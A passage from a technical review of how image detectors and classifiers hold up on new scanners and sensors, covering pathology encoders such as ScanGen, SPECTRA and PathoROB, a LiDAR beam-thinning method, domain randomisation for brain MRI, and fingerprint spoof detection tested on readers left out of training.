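where d is the distance between two sets of features. The part with m₁ and m₂ pulls two scans of one specimen together. The part with m₁ and n₁ pushes different specimens from one scanner apart until they are at least r away from each other. Without this push, h could give every specimen the same features. The paired scans for this loss came from 54 specimens, and the mutation labels came from 1,144 public slides.

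The next table shows results on 224 other specimens. Variation is the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across the six scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean.

| Encoder | Variation without ScanGen | Variation with ScanGen | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
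| GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

ScanGen reduced variation by 8 to 69 percent, and the AUC rose slightly with every encoder. But the AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.828 with one other way of combining the parts of a slide. The scores can also be positive or negative, so adding a constant to all of them could lower the measured variation without bringing the scanners any closer together.

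All six test scanners had also supplied training pairs. When Carloni and colleagues trained with only three of them, variation across all six, including those three, still fell by 27 percent. Improvement levelled off at five scanners. The best combinations always included an Aperio GT450 and a Hamamatsu, while the worst most often included two Aperio models. A developer who can afford only a few scanners should probably buy them from different makers.

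ScanGen must be retrained for each new task. SPECTRA, described in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, adjusts the encoder, so any later task can use the adjusted encoder without repeating that step. It is trained on sections of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining recipes and scanned on seven machines. Every combination of stain and scanner includes the same 16,278 small regions, called tiles.

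Each training step takes 900 tiles under two of these combinations. For each tile in one set, the encoder has to find its match in the other. In its basic form, the loss for tile i is

L_i = −log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

where s_ij is the similarity between tile i in one set and tile j in the other, and τ is fixed at 0.07. The loss is small when the true match is much more similar than the 899 alternatives. All the candidates share one scanner and one stain, so recognising the scanner doesn't help to find the match. The training adds weights amounting to less than 5 percent of the encoder's, and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 steps.

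SPECTRA was tested on seven encoders, with two scanners and three stains kept out of training. In a test with 256 candidates, it raised the share of correct matches between scanners from 75–98 percent, depending on the encoder, to more than 99 percent for all seven. Between stains, it raised the share from 56–83 percent to 88–93 percent. New slides from another hospital would probably be harder, because the test used the same tissue as the training and some comparisons were between two scanners seen in training, with only the stain being new.

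Results on other tasks mostly improved as well. The average AUC over 38 slide classification tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the encoder, but score calibration worsened for four of the seven encoders. On one collection of tumour images, TCGA-uniform, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In the archive behind this collection, the code for an image's source identifies one hospital and one type of cancer, so a classifier can use traces of the source to infer the diagnosis. SPECTRA may have removed this shortcut or useful biological information. The paper's experiments can't distinguish between the two.

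### Agreement and accuracy

An agreement test checks whether a detector gives the same answer on every scanner. It needs no labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that the detector makes on all of them. A detector that never raises an alarm would score 100 percent, and so would one that always mistakes thick glass for metal.

SimCons showed that agreement and accuracy can conflict. As Ryu and colleagues increased λ, agreement kept rising, but accuracy rose only until λ reached 0.3 and then fell. The model can reduce the penalty by always giving the same answer, like the detector that never raises an alarm.

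Agreement is more informative if the accuracy on one machine is known. Suppose a detector is right about a share p of bags on the old scanner, and a share a of the same bags receive the same answer on the new one. At worst, every answer that changed was right before, so

accuracy on the new scanner ≥ p − (1 − a)

With 90 percent accuracy on the old scanner and 95 percent agreement, accuracy on the new one is at least 85 percent.

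This guarantee is of little use when threats are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain a knife. A detector finds 80 of the knives on the old scanner and none on the new one, with no false alarms on either. Its answers on the two scanners agree for 99.2 percent of all bags, even though it misses every knife on the new one. They agree for only 20 percent of the bags with knives, so a test of agreement should report these bags separately.

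### Simulating the new machine

If engineers know how a sensor works, they can imitate its data before anyone has used it. Wei and colleagues did this in 2022 with a method called LiDAR Distillation. They had labelled scans from Waymo's 64-beam sensor and wanted a detector for the 32-beam sensor of nuScenes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Group the points of each Waymo scan by vertical angle to find out which beam produced them.
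2. Count the nuScenes beams that fall within Waymo's narrower angular range, which is 16 of the 32.
3. Thin each Waymo scan from 64 beams to 16, and delete about half of the points in each remaining beam.
4. Train a detector on the thinned scans with the original labels, and also train its features to resemble those that a teacher computes from denser scans.

The team thinned the data from 64 beams to 32 and then 16, using the detector from each stage as the teacher for the next. From nuScenes, they used only the sensor's number of beams, vertical range and average points per beam, and no training scans.

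In this test, knowing the sensor's specifications improved detection more than having its unlabelled recordings. The score was average precision for cars, judged by their outlines from above. An unadapted detector reached 32.9 on nuScenes. ST3D, a self-training method that uses unlabelled nuScenes scans, reached 35.9. LiDAR Distillation alone reached 40.7, and combining ST3D with the thinned data reached 42.0.

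A detector trained on thinned scans becomes worse on the original sensor:

| Waymo training data | Score on nuScenes | Score on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| 32 beams | 37.4 | 64.7 |
| 16 beams | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 40.7 | 53.2 |

An operator with both sensors would therefore do better to keep two detectors. The table also shows that an imperfect simulation can help. The 32-beam version recovered more than half of the possible gain, even though it was still too dense for nuScenes.

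The two datasets also differ in places, weather and car sizes. To isolate the effect of beam count, Wei and colleagues thinned test scans from KITTI to 16 beams with half the points. Average precision for 3D boxes at medium difficulty was 38.8 without adaptation, 37.0 with ST3D and 55.2 with LiDAR Distillation. The same kind of deletion produced the training scans, so the simulation matched its target almost perfectly. A real 16-beam sensor would also differ in noise and range.

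When nobody knows which machine will come next, developers can vary the simulation at random. Hoffmann reviews this approach, called domain randomisation, for brain scans. For every training step, the software generates a new image from a map of the brain's structures. It gives each structure a random brightness, then adds random amounts of blur, noise and uneven illumination, and reduces the resolution.

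Hoffmann advises that each range cover and exceed the effects expected in real data. MRI scans, for example, commonly vary in brightness by 10 to 20 percent across the image, while the suggested training range goes up to 50 percent. In earlier work that Hoffmann cites, random brightness values gave better results than realistic ones, even on the type of scan that the realistic values imitated. But if the ranges are too wide, accuracy usually declines gradually, because the task becomes too difficult or the network uses capacity on variation that it will never encounter.

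Random brightness suits brain scans because a structure can be recognised by its shape and position. In a baggage scan, brightness and colour also indicate the material, so a wide range can destroy information that the detector needs. In the earlier example, a glass bottle with an absorption of 0.55 and a steel blade with 0.70 went through scanners with different amplification. The next table shows what training on two simulated ranges would produce:

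| Simulated amplification | Recorded value for glass | Recorded value for steel | Can a threshold separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.63 to 0.77 | Yes, at 0.62 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.44 to 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.84 | No |

With the narrow range, the detector makes no mistakes on the simulated machines, but on real machines with an amplification of 0.8 or 1.2 it makes the same mistakes as in the earlier example. The wide range includes both machines, but the values for glass and steel now overlap, so the detector needs another clue, such as the object's shape or a strip of empty belt that shows how strongly the machine amplifies its signal.

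A simulation can't prove that a detector will work on real hardware. In *Domain Generalization with Quantum Enhancement for Medical Image Classification*, Xia and Wang (2026) imitated high-end, mainstream and legacy devices by changing the brightness, contrast and noise of medical images. They trained a network adversarially to ignore the simulated device, added a small simulated quantum circuit, and let the network adapt during use. Their network classified 116 of 120 test images correctly, compared with 112 for a standard network.

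A difference of four images could be due to chance. The standard network also lacked all the additions, so the result doesn't show whether the simulated devices in particular helped. The paper's confidence interval for the accuracy, roughly 81 to 93 percent, doesn't include the reported 96.7 percent. Above all, the test images were themselves simulated, so the study includes no real second machine.

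### Fingerprint readers left out of training

A stricter test is to leave out each available device in turn, train on the others, and test on the one left out. Grosz, Chugh and Jain (2020) did this in *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, using four optical fingerprint readers and a detector meant to recognise fake fingers made from materials such as gelatine or wood glue. The test used only fake materials that were also in the training data.

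The table shows sensitivity, here the share of fakes that the detector flagged, when it also flagged 0.2 percent of real fingers:

| Reader left out | Training readers | New reader | New reader, adversarial training | New reader, 200 of its images used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrika | 90.3% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| CrossMatch | 88.2% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| Digital Persona | 98.4% | 10.8% | 11.7% | 87.6% |
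| Green Bit | 92.8% | 70.7% | 64.7% | 93.8% |
| Average | 92.4% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 92.9% |

The adversarial training in the fourth column removed signs of which of the three training readers had produced an image from the features, but this didn't help with an unknown fourth reader. Features that are similar across the training readers can still differ on a new one.

The last column shows adaptation rather than domain generalisation, because the team used 100 real and 100 fake fingerprints from the new reader. They copied the reader's texture onto many older images and combined this with adversarial training. Just adding the 200 images to the training data raised the average to 83.0 percent. Anyone about to install a reader can collect that many images, so relying on generalisation alone would be careless.

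The collapse on two of the readers may be less severe than it looks. Each reader's test set had between 1,000 and 1,500 real fingerprints, so 0.2 percent is only two or three prints. If the team set the threshold separately on each test set, as is common, a few unusual fingers could have pushed it so high that most fakes passed. But the detector did no better with a different sensing technology. After training on all four optical readers, it flagged only 0.6 percent of fakes on a multispectral reader, which records the finger under several colours of light.

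*Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Fei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from training on a single reader. The network measures how clear the ridges are in each part of a fingerprint and passes unclear parts through more layers. It also uses adversarial training, but to remove the ridge directions that identify a person, not traces of the reader.

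The network flagged 95.0 percent of fakes on a Dermalog reader after training on a GreenBit reader, and 93.9 percent on the GreenBit after training on the Dermalog. The detector that Grosz and colleagues had started from flagged 47.4 and 75.2 percent in the same tests. These figures are for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, five times the rate in the 2020 study, so results are comparable only within each study.

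When the fake materials were new as well, the network's sensitivity fell to 68.1 and 71.7 percent. It was 88.9 percent overall for new materials on familiar readers, so changing the reader lowered sensitivity by roughly 17 to 21 points. This combination matters for security because an operator who chooses a new reader still can't control which material an attacker uses.

### Whether scale is enough

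Large pretrained encoders take training on many sources much further, since their training data can include hundreds of thousands of slides. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, created a benchmark called PathoROB to test how strongly such encoders respond to the hospital instead of the tissue. For each image, it looks at the images with the most similar features and calculates a robustness index:

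index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours from another hospital with the same tissue class, and OS counts neighbours from the same hospital with a different class. If SO is 60 and OS is 40, the index is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6. A perfectly robust encoder would score 1.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the results for 20 encoders, whose scores on the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Encoders with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), but about half of the variation remains unexplained. Larger collections may also come from more hospitals and scanners, so the benefit may come from variety as much as quantity.

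*HERO* (2026) partly supports this view. Its encoder, trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms, has the highest PathoROB index in the paper's comparison, although the next-best encoders were trained on far larger archives. The encoders also differ in design and training, so the three platforms may not explain its score. Thiringer and colleagues found that larger encoders were not reliably more stable, which also suggests that size alone is not enough.

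Brief additional training seems to achieve more than scale has so far. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Midnight-12k, an encoder trained on comparatively little data, rose from 0.759 to 0.924, above the 0.886 of the best encoder without the extra training. An older encoder, Phikon, reached only 0.630. SPECTRA produced similar gains of 0.05 to 0.37, but its developers chose the final versions by this same index, which somewhat inflates the gains. As of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues' paper did not describe their method, so it is hard to assess.

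The index compares hospitals, which differ in staining and surgical technique as well as scanners. An example from Filiot and colleagues suggests that the scanner can account for much of the difference. They plotted the features that the encoder Phikon-v2 computed for lymph node images from five Dutch centres. Images from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, and images from the other two centres, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. After the extra training, the images grouped by whether they contained cancer, even though none of the five centres had supplied training data.

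Comparisons between encoders also depend on which images the index includes. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the index leaves out any image that has neither kind of neighbour. Extra training changes the neighbours, so the scores before and after training may describe partly different sets of images.
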